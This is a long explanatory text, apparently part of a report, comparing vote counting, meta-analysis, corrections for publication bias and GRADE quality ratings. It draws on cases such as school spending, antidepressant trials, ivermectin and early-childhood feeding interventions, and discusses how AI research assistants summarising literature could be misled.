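Suppose each small study has 25 participants and an effect size of 0.9, and the large study has an effect size of 0.02. The inverse-variance formula gives the large study 92% of the weight. The pooled estimate is 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.25, so there is no good evidence of a benefit, and a large benefit is very unlikely.

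Vote counting is even more misleading when a paper reports several results and a single significant one is enough for it to count as a vote in favour. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, criticise a review that did this when assessing whether situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on around them, predicts task performance. A paper got full marks if at least one of its correlations was significant, even if nine others were not.

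Bakdash and colleagues calculated that a typical correlation in these papers, from 24 participants, had a 41% chance of being significant in the predicted direction. If a paper reports three independent correlations like this, the chance that at least one is significant is 1 − 0.59³, or 79%. If there were no relationship, the chance would still be 14% with three correlations and 40% with ten. A language model that labels papers from abstracts could easily apply the same rule, counting a paper as support if at least one correlation is significant, without anyone intending it.

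### The dispute over school spending

The best-known dispute between counting and pooling concerned American schools. During the 1980s, the economist Eric Hanushek collected published estimates of how school resources relate to pupils' results after adjusting for family background. His 1989 review contained 65 estimates for spending per pupil. Thirteen were positive and significant, 3 negative and significant, and 49 not significant. Hanushek concluded that there was no strong or systematic relationship between spending and performance. The claim was important because courts and state legislatures were arguing about how to fund schools.

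His own figures look different when we consider the direction of each estimate. Of the 49 non-significant estimates, 25 were positive, 13 were negative, and 11 had no reported direction. Including the significant estimates, 38 of the 54 with a known direction (70%) were positive. A sign test gives a p-value of about 0.004, although this overstates the evidence because many estimates came from the same publications. There were also 13 significant positive results, far more than the one or two we would expect by chance if spending made no difference.

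Hedges, Richard Laine and Rob Greenwald reanalysed Hanushek's studies in a 1994 article, *Does Money Matter?* They first combined the p-values and rejected the hypothesis that spending had no positive effect in any study. They then estimated the size of the effect. In the median result, an extra $500 per pupil, about 10% of average spending at the time, was associated with a rise in achievement of 0.7 standard deviations. This would be a huge gain, equal to more than 10 points on the chess researchers' mathematics test.

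The title of Hanushek's reply, *Money Might Matter Somewhere*, makes a fair point about the combined p-values, since a single study with a real effect is enough to reject the hypothesis that spending never helps. Hanushek also objected that the reanalysis had to leave out estimates with no reported direction, which were all non-significant, and that this tilted the sample towards positive findings. His broader policy argument was that some schools may spend extra money well, but the variation in results gave legislators no reason to expect that schools in general would.

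Both sides had a point, but Hanushek's count could not support his conclusion. If spending had a modest effect that most studies were too imprecise to detect, we would expect many non-significant estimates. The 0.7 figure was also hard to believe, because districts that spend more differ from others in many ways, and adjusting statistically for family background may not remove all of those differences.

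Later studies were better at separating the effect of money from the effect of wealthy parents because they used events such as court-ordered funding reforms. Kirabo Jackson and Claire Mackevicius pooled 31 of these studies in a 2024 meta-analysis. An extra $1,000 per pupil for four years raised test scores by about 0.03 standard deviations and college attendance by 2.8 percentage points. After inflation, $1,000 is fairly close to the $500 in the earlier analysis. Hedges, Laine and Greenwald were right that money helps on average, but their estimate of its effect on test scores was probably much too high. Pooling showed the positive effect that vote counting had missed, but it did not remove any bias the original studies shared.

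### Unlike studies and varying effects

Meta-analysis attracted fierce critics from the start. Viechtbauer's examples include the psychologist Hans Eysenck, who called it "mega-silliness" in 1978, and the epidemiologist Alvan Feinstein, who called it "statistical alchemy" in 1995. A common complaint is that it mixes apples and oranges by averaging studies with different participants, treatments and tests.

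Glass considers the objection to averaging different studies the most wrongheaded criticism of all. Any two studies differ in many ways, and if they were identical there would be no point in comparing them. Researchers who raise this objection also average different people within a study. Glass imagines three studies of class size, one in algebra, one in geometry and one in American history. If smaller classes do better in all three, we have learned something about class size. A reader who cares only about mathematics can set the history study aside.

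This reply works when the question is broad enough to cover all the studies. It would not justify averaging ivermectin's effects on mice and on cancer patients, though a vote count that mixes the two is no better.

An average can also hide important differences between studies, even when the studies belong together. In an example Glass invented, a hundred studies of distance learning have an average effect of only 0.10. A college might reject distance learning on that basis, even though the average distance learner in mathematics does better than 74% of classroom students. Pillemer and Light (1980), in *Synthesizing Outcomes*, urge reviewers to look closely at each study's participants, setting and exact treatment, because these details are needed to explain conflicting results.

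Heterogeneity is variation in the true effect from study to study. A fixed-effect analysis usually assumes that there is none, so every study estimates the same true effect and results differ only by chance. A random-effects analysis assumes that the true effects vary around an average, with a standard deviation called τ (tau). It estimates τ from how much more the results vary than their standard errors would predict, then adds τ² to each study's variance before calculating the weights. This makes the weights more equal and usually widens the confidence interval.

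The interval still describes only the average effect. Deeks and colleagues warn that with many studies it can be very narrow even when the effects differ greatly from place to place. They recommend also showing a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect of a new, similar study would probably fall. The formula is:

average ± *t* × √(τ² + SE²)

Here SE is the standard error of the average, and *t* is a multiplier that is a little over 2 for about twenty studies and larger for fewer.

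In a 1968 experiment on teachers' expectations, Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson told teachers that certain pupils were about to bloom intellectually. They had picked the pupils at random, but these children gained 3.8 more IQ points than their classmates, or 0.30 standard deviations. Other researchers then got conflicting results. Viechtbauer combines 19 results and finds an average effect of 0.08, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.18 and a τ² of 0.02. The average effect is small, but the prediction interval runs from about −0.24 to 0.40, so the effect could be substantial in some schools and absent or harmful in others.

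The pooled data also offer an explanation. In some experiments, the teachers already knew the children and so may not have believed the researchers' false information. Viechtbauer's analysis estimates an effect of 0.41 when teachers had no earlier contact with the pupils, falling by 0.16 with each week of contact. Counting positive and negative studies could not have produced that estimate. Such patterns still need caution, because nobody randomly assigned the amount of contact, and a reviewer who tries enough explanations will find one that fits by chance.

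*Vote Counting Is Dead (Except When It Isn't)*, a blog post about ecology, simulates 30 studies to show how summaries of the same results can conflict. The true effects averaged 0.3 but varied with a standard deviation of 0.4. Eighteen estimates were positive, so one reviewer could write that most studies suggest a benefit. Only eight were significant, so another could write that most found no effect. The random-effects average was 0.23, and the prediction interval ran from −0.83 to 1.29, which correctly shows that the effect depends heavily on the setting. Pooling described the uncertainty better than either count, although the average was not quite significant because its confidence interval began just below zero.

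Random-effects models are also unreliable when a research assistant has found only a handful of comparable trials. Haghnejad and Farahati note that the standard confidence interval is often too narrow in this case, because it treats τ as known when it is only a rough estimate. A common correction can make the interval too wide to be useful. With two studies, it replaces the usual multiplier of 1.96 with 12.71. Deeks and colleagues advise reviewers with two or three studies to calculate both intervals and compare them. They encourage prediction intervals only when there are about five studies or more and the small studies do not differ systematically from the large ones.

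### Precise but biased averages

Cook and Leviton raised a more serious objection in 1980. Averaging cancels out errors only if they fall in both directions. If most of the studies exaggerate an effect, the pooled estimate will exaggerate it too, and adding similar studies will only narrow the interval around the wrong number. Cook and Leviton accepted that traditional reviews can be just as biased, but they worried that naive readers would put more trust in a pooled estimate because it looks objective and precise.

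A pooled answer such as "chess raises scores by 4.9 points, with an interval from 1.6 to 8.2" sounds like a measurement, and few readers will ask whether the trials behind it were sound. The 0.7 figure for school spending had this problem. A tally of 41% "yes" also seems more reliable than it is, but to a lesser extent.

Early defenders of meta-analysis replied that reviewers can test for bias instead of assuming that it cancels out. Glass preferred to include studies of every quality and then check whether the better ones gave different answers. In the psychotherapy research, Smith and Glass found that an index of study quality explained only about 1% of the variation in effect sizes. In research on class size and achievement, however, well-controlled studies showed a marked benefit from smaller classes, while poorly controlled ones showed little. When results differ by quality, the reviewer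 can give more weight to the better studies, but this check works only if some sound studies exist and the index measures the right faults.

A random-effects model does not solve the problem of bias. Deeks and colleagues point out that its average is correct only if overestimates and underestimates balance out, which is unlikely. The model can even make the bias worse, because it gives relatively more weight to small studies, which are often more biased.

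In the example of two small positive studies and one large null study, the choice of model matters a lot. Because the small studies' results differ so much from the large one's, a standard random-effects calculation estimates τ² at 0.29. This cuts the large study's share of the weight from 92% to 44% and raises the pooled estimate from the fixed-effect value of 0.09 to 0.51, with an interval from −0.19 to 1.22. An assistant that reported 0.51 without the interval would present a negligible effect as a medium-sized one.

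When small and large studies differ like this, Deeks and colleagues consider both models problematic. They suggest that reviewers show both results or neither, or repeat the analysis without the small studies. The reviewer still cannot tell from either formula whether the two small trials were lucky, badly run, or the only two published out of a dozen.

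## The case for correcting for unpublished results

If journals have published only two of a dozen trials, counting or pooling those two will not show what the other ten found. Many researchers who study publication bias therefore distrust any summary of published results until someone has estimated what is missing. The missing results include whole studies that were less likely to be published because of what they found, and unfavourable outcomes that researchers left out of their reports.

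### How selection distorts a tally

Suppose researchers complete 1,000 studies of a treatment. A share *p* of the studies get significant results, and journals publish all of those. Non-significant results appear at a relative rate *s*, so if *s* is 0.2, they are one-fifth as likely to appear. Journals then contain 1,000 × *p* significant studies and 1,000 × (1 − *p*) × *s* non-significant ones, which gives:

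share of published studies that are significant = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*s*)

If the treatment does nothing, 50 of the 1,000 studies will be significant by chance. With *s* at 0.05, only about 48 of the other 950 are published, so 51% of the published studies report a significant effect. Half of the chance results will favour the untreated group. If journals publish those as rarely as null results, 34% of published studies will significantly favour the treatment, compared with 2.5% of all studies.

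Now suppose the treatment works and each study has 34% power, like the studies of 20 treated and 20 untreated people in the previous section. If *s* is 0.2, journals publish 340 significant studies and 132 others, so 72% of the published studies are significant. Selection happens to move the count towards the right answer here, because most of the 1,000 studies missed the effect. But if *s* were 0.02, 72% of the published studies of a useless treatment would also be significant, and a reader who sees only the tally cannot tell the two cases apart.

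*Prying Open the File Drawer* (Sparks, 2009) recounts the extreme case that the psychologist Robert Rosenthal described in 1979. In this case, journals contain only the 5% of studies that found an effect by chance, while the other 95% stay in researchers' file drawers. In the formula, *s* is then zero and every published study is significant.

Selection is usually milder than that. *From case-control averages to validated subgroups*, a review of psychiatric biomarkers, gives figures for 238 completed trials funded by one research institute. Of the positive trials, 86% were published, compared with 53% of the negative ones, so *s* was about 0.62. That still raised the share of positive trials from 36% among completed trials to 48% among published ones.

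The formula can also be used in reverse, to estimate the share of "yes" results among all completed studies from the share among published ones. Tay, who lists "publication bias blindness" among the Consensus Meter's faults, imagines a meter that shows 80% "yes". If the labels followed significance, the share among all completed studies would be 80% with no selection, 71% with *s* at 0.62, 44% at 0.2 and 17% at 0.05. Consensus reduces the problem somewhat, Tay notes, by including preprints, which researchers can post without a journal's approval, but this does not help with studies that nobody wrote up.

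Pooling does not solve the problem either. In the example with 34% power, the true effect is 0.5 standard deviations. The significant studies average about 0.85, and the non-significant ones about 0.33. Averaging all 1,000 studies would give the true effect, but when *s* is 0.2, the published studies average about 0.7.

Selective reporting within studies also raises *p*. If researchers test a useless treatment on five independent outcomes and present any significant one as their main finding, *p* rises from 0.05 to 0.23, and with *s* at 0.05 the published share rises from 51% to 85%. The increase is smaller in real studies, whose outcomes are usually correlated, but the practice seems to be common. *Robust Bayesian meta-analysis* (Bartoš, Maier and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey which estimated that 78% of researchers had failed to disclose all of a study's measures and 36% had stopped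 collecting data once a result was significant. Critics of the survey think these figures are too high.

### Antidepressants in journals and in regulators' files

Companies that want to sell a drug in the United States must register their trials with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), specify the main outcome in advance and later submit the results. The agency's files therefore include trials that never reached a journal. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) took 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, from these files and looked for a journal article on each.

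| Evidence | Positive trials | Pooled effect size |
|---|---|---|
| All 74 trials, from FDA files | 38 of 74 (51%) | 0.31 |
| The 51 published trials, from FDA files | 37 of 51 (73%) | 0.37 |
| The same 51 trials, from journal articles | 48 of 51 (94%) | 0.41 |

Unpublished trials explain the rise from 51% to 73%. Journals had published 37 of the 38 positive trials but only 14 of the other 36, so *s* was 0.40. Selective reporting explains the further rise to 94%. Eleven articles highlighted a favourable result that was not the trial's planned main outcome, and nine of them left out the planned outcome.

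A count of the journal articles would have shown almost unanimous support for the drugs, although the full set of trials was evenly split. Pooling the published results overstated the drugs' effect by about a third, which is a serious error but much smaller than the error from counting. The drugs still beat placebo when Turner and colleagues included every trial. The researchers could not tell whether companies had held back the missing articles or journals had rejected them.

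An assistant that reads only abstracts can also mistake negative trials for positive ones. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* adds 31 trials of newer drugs to the original 74, making 105. The FDA considered 53 of them positive. Journals published 52 of those 53, along with 25 of the other 52. Ten of these 25 were reported as positive because the articles omitted or switched outcomes. Another five were reported as negative, but their abstracts concluded that the drug worked. A language model that labelled every abstract correctly would therefore count 67 of 77 papers, or 87%, as a "yes", although the FDA considered only half of the 105 trials positive.

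Reporting has improved since then. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials. Of the other 15, seven (47%) were published in a way that matched the FDA's conclusion, compared with 11% for the older drugs under a slightly revised classification. The pooled effect was 0.29 in the journals and 0.24 in the FDA data. This difference disappeared when the analysis included only doses that the FDA had clearly approved.

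The drug vilazodone is an exception to the average. The 2022 update lists seven trials of it, and only the two positive ones appeared in journals. A complete search of the journals, with every label correct, would have produced a tally of 100% "yes" for a drug that had failed in five of the seven trials.

### Ordinary papers and studies published whatever the result

Most fields have no regulator with a complete set of results. Researchers can instead compare ordinary papers with registered reports, which a journal reviews and accepts before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

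If missing studies explained the whole gap, null results would have to reach ordinary journals at about one-thirtieth the rate of positive ones. That is far below the rates in the psychiatric trials, so other causes probably contribute. In ordinary papers, researchers may report outcomes selectively or present an unexpected finding as their original hypothesis. They may also choose the registered format for claims they already doubt, in which case some of the gap is not bias.

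Effect sizes show a similar pattern. Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson (2020), in *Comparing meta-analyses and preregistered multiple-laboratory replication projects*, compared meta-analyses with large replications on 15 topics in psychology. In each replication, many laboratories ran the same experiment to a plan fixed in advance. The two estimates differed significantly for 12 of the topics, and the meta-analyses' effects were on average almost three times as large. Three common statistical corrections did little to improve the meta-analyses.

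*The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature* (Lewis, Mathur and colleagues, 2022) shows that publication bias probably does not explain the whole difference between meta-analyses and replications. Its worst-case correction discards every significant favourable study from the meta-analyses and averages the rest, which could not owe their publication to a significant favourable result. For 13 topics where the meta-analysis had found the larger effect, this cut the average effect from 0.39 to 0.17, but in eight of them the corrected effect was still larger than the replication's.

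Lewis and colleagues suspect that some effects depend on details that a standard protocol leaves out. In one original experiment, non-Muslim British students imagined meeting a British Muslim, which made them more willing to meet Muslims in real life. The replication used "Muslim" as the outgroup at 34 of its 35 sites, across countries where prejudice against Muslims probably varies. The meta-analyses were still informative, because topics with larger meta-analytic effects tended to have larger effects in the replications (a correlation of 0.72). The worst-case correction assumes that journals select only on significance and direction. If they also prefer larger effects among the non-significant results, some bias remains after the correction.

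The SCORE programme, a much larger project, supports the same conclusion without relying on meta-analyses. *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) summarises the programme, which assessed 3,900 claims from the social and behavioural sciences and tested a subset of them. Half of its well-powered replications reproduced the original significant result, typically with a substantially smaller effect.

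### Estimating what is missing from what is published

The oldest approach is to look for a gap in a funnel plot, a graph of each study's effect size against its standard error. Large studies cluster near the average, and small ones scatter widely on both sides, so an unbiased collection looks like a symmetrical funnel. If small studies with disappointing results are missing, the wide end will have fewer studies on one side. The trim-and-fill method estimates how many studies are missing from that side, adds mirror images of studies on the opposite side, and recalculates the average.

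A lopsided funnel plot does not prove publication bias, since the larger effects in small trials may be real, for example because the treatment was delivered more carefully. A symmetrical plot does not rule out publication bias either. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* presents funnel plots of the published trials from the 2008 comparison. The plots showed no visible asymmetry for any of the 12 drugs, although 23 of the 74 trials were missing. The missing trials were about as large as the published ones (median 146 patients against 153), which may explain why their absence left no visible gap among the small studies.

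#### PET-PEESE

Regression methods use the funnel plot's pattern to calculate a corrected estimate. If journals favour significant results, the imprecise studies they publish will tend to report larger effects, because imprecise studies need larger observed effects to be significant. The precision-effect test (PET) fits a straight line to the studies' effects and standard errors, then extends it to a standard error of zero to predict the result of an infinitely large study.

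A variant of PET called PEESE uses the square of the standard error and works better when the effect is real. In the combined method, PET-PEESE, the analyst reports the PEESE estimate if PET finds an effect at a lenient threshold, and the PET estimate otherwise.

This correction can be badly wrong when there are few studies. In the previous section's example of two small positive studies and one large null study, fixed-effect pooling gave 0.09 and random-effects pooling gave 0.51. PET gives −0.20, which would mean that the treatment does harm, although no study found any. PEESE gives −0.02. Bartoš and colleagues warn that PET-PEESE is especially unreliable with ten studies or fewer, with very large heterogeneity, or when every study has low power.

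#### Selection models

A selection model estimates *s* instead of relying on the shape of the funnel. The common three-parameter version estimates the average effect, the heterogeneity and the relative chance that a non-significant result gets published. Lewis and colleagues explain the logic with a case in which that relative chance is known. If journals are five times as likely to publish significant favourable results as other results, the analyst can give each of the other published results five times its usual weight to make up for the unpublished ones. In the example with 34% power, this brings the average of 0.7 back to 0.5.

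In practice, the analyst has to estimate *s* from the same published studies, and if almost all of them are significant, there is little to estimate it from. The models also assume that a result's publication depends only on the range its p-value falls into. They perform well on simulated data that meet this assumption, but according to Bartoš and colleagues, they often correct too little on real data.

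Neither method directly recovers outcomes that researchers left out of published papers. *Adjusting for Outcome Reporting Bias in Meta-analysis* (2026) proposes filling in the missing outcomes with sets of plausible values. The analyst must still assume how strongly reporting depended on the results, and a wrong assumption can leave the estimate biased.

#### Averaging over models

Since nobody knows which assumptions are right, Bartoš and colleagues' method, robust Bayesian meta-analysis, averages over 36 models. The models differ on whether there is an effect, on heterogeneity, and on the form of publication bias, if any. Each model starts with a probability, which rises if the model predicts the observed results well and falls if it predicts them badly. The final estimate weights each model by its updated probability.

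The example is nine experiments from 2011 in which the psychologist Daryl Bem claimed to show that people can sense future events. The Bayes factor in the table is how many times better the models with an effect predicted the data than the models without one, so a value below 1 counts against precognition.

| Corrections in the average | Estimated effect | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|
| Selection for significance in either direction | 0.15 | 98 |
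| The same, plus selection for favourable results | 0.10 | 1.9 |
| PET and PEESE only | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| All of the above | 0.04 | 0.48 |

An analyst who used only the first correction would report strong evidence that people can see the future. The full average gives slight evidence against precognition, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.21, which suggests that nine such experiments cannot settle the question.

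Bartoš and colleagues also tested the corrections on the 15 topics from Kvarven and colleagues. By their calculation, uncorrected meta-analyses overestimated the replications' effects by a factor of 2.6. The factor was 2.3 after trim and fill, 2.2 with the three-parameter selection model, 1.3 with PET-PEESE and 1.2 with the Bayesian average.

PET-PEESE did well on average, but its errors on individual topics were almost as large as those of uncorrected pooling, and it missed four of the eight effects that the replications detected. The Bayesian average had smaller errors, but its results were inconclusive on 12 of the 15 topics under the test's strict standard of evidence. The ranking also depends on treating the replications as the truth, which Lewis and colleagues dispute.

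### Large surveys and conflicting corrections

In *Footprint of publication selection bias on meta-analyses in medicine, environmental sciences, psychology* (2022), Bartoš, Maier and colleagues applied Bayesian corrections to more than 68,000 meta-analyses.

| Field | Median probability of an effect, before and after correction | Average overestimation factor |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 38% → 30% | 1.6 |
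| Environmental sciences | 99.8% → 71% | 1.8 |
| Psychology | 99% → 56% | 1.4 |
| Economics | 99.9% → 30% | 2.2 |

If these figures are right, an effect that looks nearly certain in a typical economics meta-analysis probably doesn't exist once publication bias is corrected for. But the figures come from models of the published results, and there is no complete record to check them against. Real differences between studies can produce some of the same patterns as publication bias.

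Other methods have found much less severe publication bias. Li and colleagues cite Maya Mathur and Tyler VanderWeele, who analyzed many meta-analyses in medicine and psychology and found that the bias was generally mild. Developmental psychology was an exception, though the sample included only five meta-analyses from that field.

Two teams reached different conclusions from nearly the same data. Sladekova, Webb and Field (2022) collected 433 psychology meta-analyses, chose a correction to suit the apparent conditions of each, and concluded that publication bias inflates effects only slightly. In *Meta-analyses in psychology often overestimate evidence for and size of effects* (2023), Bartoš, Maier and colleagues reanalysed 406 of them with the Bayesian average and found that more than half notably overestimated the effect.

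They describe the earlier approach as a Catch-22, because an analyst must know the true effect, the heterogeneity and the amount of bias to choose the right correction, but needs the right correction to learn them. The Bayesian average avoids that choice. However, none of its models directly represents researchers adjusting their analyses until a result is significant, so it can overcorrect where that practice is common.

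Research on ego depletion, the idea that self-control runs down with use, shows how much an estimate can depend on the choice of correction. Replication Index's *Assumption Checking Prevents Assumption Hacking in Multiverse Meta-Analyses* (2025) compares corrections on one set of studies. PET suggests a true effect near zero, and a selection model suggests 0.33. *Reducing the biases of the conventional meta-analysis of correlations*, which favours PET-PEESE, credits the method with anticipating a failed replication of ego depletion. That success is weaker evidence than it seems, because a method that tends to push estimates down will often be right about effects that do not exist. Simulations in another Replication Index post, *Beyond Carter et al. (2019)* (2025), show that PET can turn a true effect of 0.2 into an estimate of −0.4.

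Simulations have not shown that any one correction method is clearly best. Bartoš, Pawel and Siepe (2025), in *Living Synthetic Benchmarks*, ran the main methods on simulated data from four earlier studies. Almost all of the methods reported significant effects where none existed so often that a significant result carried little information. The only exception was the Bayesian average, which Bartoš helped to develop. Non-significant results were more informative.

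The small number of studies is an even more basic limit. *Beyond Publication-Bias Detection* (2026) discusses simulations in which tests could detect bias when every non-significant result was missing, but lost most of their power when as few as 10% of those results appeared. It concludes that detecting bias with fewer than 100 studies is "practically impossible". The median medical meta-analysis among the 68,000 had five studies, and Consensus summarises at most 50 papers. An assistant could easily run a correction on so few studies, since *Meta-Analysis with JASP, Part II* (2025) describes the Bayesian average as a menu option in a statistics program. But the result would often depend more on the method's assumptions than on the data.

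A more modest approach is to assume various levels of selection and report how the answer changes. The three invented chess trials from the previous section had a pooled effect of 0.33, and only trial A was significant. The worst-case method of Lewis and colleagues drops trial A and pools the other two, which gives 0.37, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.72. Three trials are far too few to estimate *s*, but this result shows that a preference for significant results cannot explain the apparent benefit. Flaws in the trials could still explain it, as could a preference for favourable results of any size.

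Li and colleagues forecast the results of two large replications of infant research, correcting for assumed levels of selection. The correction made the forecasts less overoptimistic, and the team recommends correcting by default. But in one of the two projects, none of their methods produced 95% prediction intervals that contained 95% of the laboratories' results. Where no correction is credible, a reviewer can at least lower the rating for certainty of evidence.

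### Looking up the missing trials

Correcting for unpublished results means inferring what is missing, but in medicine a reviewer can often look it up. Trial registries are public databases in which researchers describe a trial, ideally before it starts. The American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000. Leading medical journals began requiring registration for publication in 2005, and a 2007 law required companies and researchers to register many trials of drugs and devices and to post basic results.

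A registry entry without a matching paper is direct evidence of a gap in the published literature, and it shows how many patients the missing trial planned to include. *Copas-Jackson-type bounds for publication bias over a general class of selection models* (2025) cites several methods that use registry records to correct for publication bias, so the analyst does not have to infer everything from the published studies.

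Registries have gaps too. The 2022 antidepressant update found six trials that had never appeared in a journal, including the five of vilazodone, and lists no registry number for any of them. A search of ClinicalTrials.gov would probably have missed all six, and only the FDA's reviews revealed them. Enforcement is also weak. Turner and colleagues report that the government has left more than $5 billion in accrued fines uncollected, and that many journals still publish trials that researchers registered late or not at all. The 2007 law does not cover a trial of chess lessons, so an empty registry search would mean very little for most questions about education.

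For a question about a drug, an assistant could search the registry for completed trials and match them to papers by registration number. If the number is missing, it could compare the drug, doses, number of patients, length of treatment and lead investigator, as Turner and colleagues did by hand in 2008. It could then use any results posted without a paper, and check whether each paper's headline result is the outcome the researchers registered. For drugs on the American market, it could also read the FDA's public reviews. For vilazodone, the assistant could have reported seven trials, including two positive ones published in journals and five negative ones that were unpublished.

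The assistant will sometimes fail to match a trial to its paper, and a recent trial may have no paper because the researchers are still writing it. The assistant should therefore describe trials for which it finds no paper as "completed, no results found" and give their completion dates, without counting them as negative.

Retracted papers need a different check, because they should no longer count. If two of the seven "yes" papers in Tay's chess example had been retracted, the "yes" share would fall from 41% to 33%. Looking up each paper's retraction status is much easier than finding unpublished trials. The assistant would also need to check whether any meta-analysis in its results included a retracted study, since the retraction does not change the average the meta-analysis already reported.

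It is hard to tell which assistants do any of this now. Tay's 2025 review of Consensus lists filters for year, journal rank, citations, study design, sample size, field and country, and an option to exclude preprints. It mentions no check for unreported trials or retractions, although Tay notes that even rigorous journals publish papers they later retract. The company may run checks the review does not cover, or may have added them since.

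Some existing filters could worsen selection bias. A medical mode limits the search to clinical guidelines and about 1,000 leading journals. Tay notes that high-impact journals prefer novel and surprising findings, which are less likely to replicate. Excluding preprints removes one of the few places where a search might find a null result that no journal accepted.

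## The case for weighting studies by quality

Even a complete record of published and unpublished trials would include some badly run ones. If ten weak studies exaggerate the benefit of chess and two sound ones find none, a count favours chess by ten to two, and a pooled average will probably also be too high. Many people who write medical guidelines therefore want a few sound studies to outweigh many weak ones.

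### Confounding, randomisation and blinding

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, some doctors gave hospital patients the antiparasitic drug ivermectin. *Misleading Meta-Analyses during COVID-19 Pandemic* describes a study of 280 patients in four Florida hospitals, in which those who received the drug were less likely to die.

Randomised trials have not confirmed this. *The role of ivermectin in the prevention and treatment of SARS-CoV-2 infection* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) covers 40 trials with 23,243 participants. Among hospital patients, the risk ratio for death (the risk in the treated group divided by the risk in the comparison group) was 0.94, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 1.20. That is a 6% lower risk of death in the treated group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

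The Florida study was observational, meaning that the researchers recorded which patients doctors treated with the drug but didn't assign the treatment themselves. This allows confounding, where the groups differ in something besides the treatment that affects the outcome. Suppose that ivermectin does nothing, and that 10% of moderately ill patients and 30% of severely ill patients die. Doctors give the drug to 80 moderately ill patients and 20 severely ill ones, while 50 of each go without it. The treated group will have 8 + 6 = 14 deaths and the untreated group 5 + 15 = 20, so the drug will seem to prevent 30% of deaths.

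Researchers can correct for differences in severity of illness by comparing moderately ill patients with each other and severely ill patients with each other. But they can adjust only for differences that someone measured well. Statisticians call the remaining bias residual confounding.

Randomisation also deals with differences nobody measured. If chance decides who gets the drug, severely ill patients will be in both groups in similar numbers, and the standard error already allows for any remaining imbalance. The doctor who enrols patients must not know which group comes next, a safeguard called allocation concealment. Otherwise he might delay enrolling a very sick patient until the next place is in the group that doesn't get the drug.

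Blinding protects a trial from bias after patients have joined their groups. A doctor who knows which patients are taking ivermectin may treat the others differently or rate their symptoms as more severe, and a placebo that looks like the drug prevents this. Knowing a patient's group can hardly bias the recording of a death, but it can still affect what other treatment the patient gets.

The disagreement over ivermectin does not prove that confounding produced the Florida result. The trials' interval is still consistent with about a quarter fewer deaths, and chance may have contributed to the hospitals' result along with healthier patients in the treated group.

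### How GRADE reaches a rating

The most widely used system for turning such concerns into a rating is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which Cochrane has adopted for its reviews. Reviewers take all the evidence on one outcome and rate its certainty as high, moderate, low or very low.

*Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains part of a simplified version of GRADE. One of its examples comes from a Cochrane review of ways to get children aged five and under to eat more fruit and vegetables. In 15 trials with 1,976 children, feeding interventions such as repeatedly offering a vegetable raised vegetable consumption by 0.44 standard deviations (interval 0.24 to 0.65).

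Observational studies start with a rating of low because residual confounding is always possible. Randomised trials, including the vegetable trials, start at high. Reviewers can then lower the rating on five grounds.

Reviewers first assess each trial's risk of bias by checking the randomisation, allocation concealment, blinding and missing data, then class the trial as low or high risk overall. If high-risk trials have more than about 55% or 65% of the weight in the meta-analysis, reviewers usually keep every trial and lower the certainty rating. Ten of the vegetable trials were at high risk and had 69% of the weight, so the reviewers lowered the rating.

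If low-risk trials have at least 35% or 45% of the weight, reviewers compare their results with those of the high-risk trials. Guyatt and colleagues describe a review of steroids for pneumonia in which the drugs shortened hospital stays by 1.0 day in three low-risk trials and by 4.4 days in six high-risk trials. The reviewers used only the low-risk trials and did not lower the rating. When the two groups agree, reviewers use all the trials and also do not lower the rating, because flaws in a trial do not always bias its results.

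Reviewers should also consider which way a bias would push the result. In unblinded trials of the malaria drug primaquine, doctors who knew a patient was taking it would have been quicker to blame it for symptoms. The trials still found no increase in side effects, so the lack of blinding made that finding more convincing.

The second ground is inconsistency. According to *Core GRADE 3*, reviewers judge it by how far apart the studies' estimates are and how much their confidence intervals overlap. To judge it for the vegetable trials, a reviewer would need to see the 15 separate results, not just the average of 0.44.

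The third ground is indirectness. Evidence is indirect when the people, treatments or outcomes studied differ from those in the question and the effect would probably differ too. The vegetable trials are direct evidence about what small children eat, but only indirect evidence about whether they will be healthier at twenty.

The fourth ground is imprecision. To judge it, reviewers must decide what they want to be certain of, which *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) calls the target of the rating. If parents want to know whether the feeding interventions work at all, the interval is precise enough, because its lower end is well above zero. If they would use the interventions only for a gain of at least 0.3 standard deviations, reviewers would have reason to lower the rating, because the interval includes values on both sides of that threshold.

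The fifth ground is publication bias, which reviewers record as either "undetected" or "strongly suspected", based partly on the funnel plots and tests covered in the previous section. They should suspect it when all the studies are small and companies paid for most of them. Guyatt and colleagues give the example of 11 trials of flavonoids for haemorrhoids, each with 40 to 234 participants and all funded by industry. The vegetable trials were also small, at about 130 children each, so a reviewer should check who paid for them.

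If risk of bias is the only problem and lowers the rating by one level, the vegetable evidence is rated moderate. According to *Assessing causality in epidemiology*, that rating officially means the true effect is probably close to the estimate but could be substantially different. A problem on any of the other four grounds would reduce the rating to low or very low.

Reviewers can also raise the rating of well-conducted observational studies. A risk ratio above 2 or below 0.5 can add one level, and one above 5 or below 0.2 can add two, because few confounders are strong enough to create such large differences. Babies who slept on their fronts had about 4.5 times the odds of sudden infant death of babies who slept on their backs, which would raise the evidence from low to moderate. Smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer by far more than five, so the evidence for that link could be rated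 high without any randomised trials.

The other reason to raise a rating is a dose-response pattern, in which more exposure goes with a larger effect. This pattern can be misleading. Several studies found that people who drank more coffee had more pancreatic cancer, but the cause was smoking, and heavy smokers drank more coffee.

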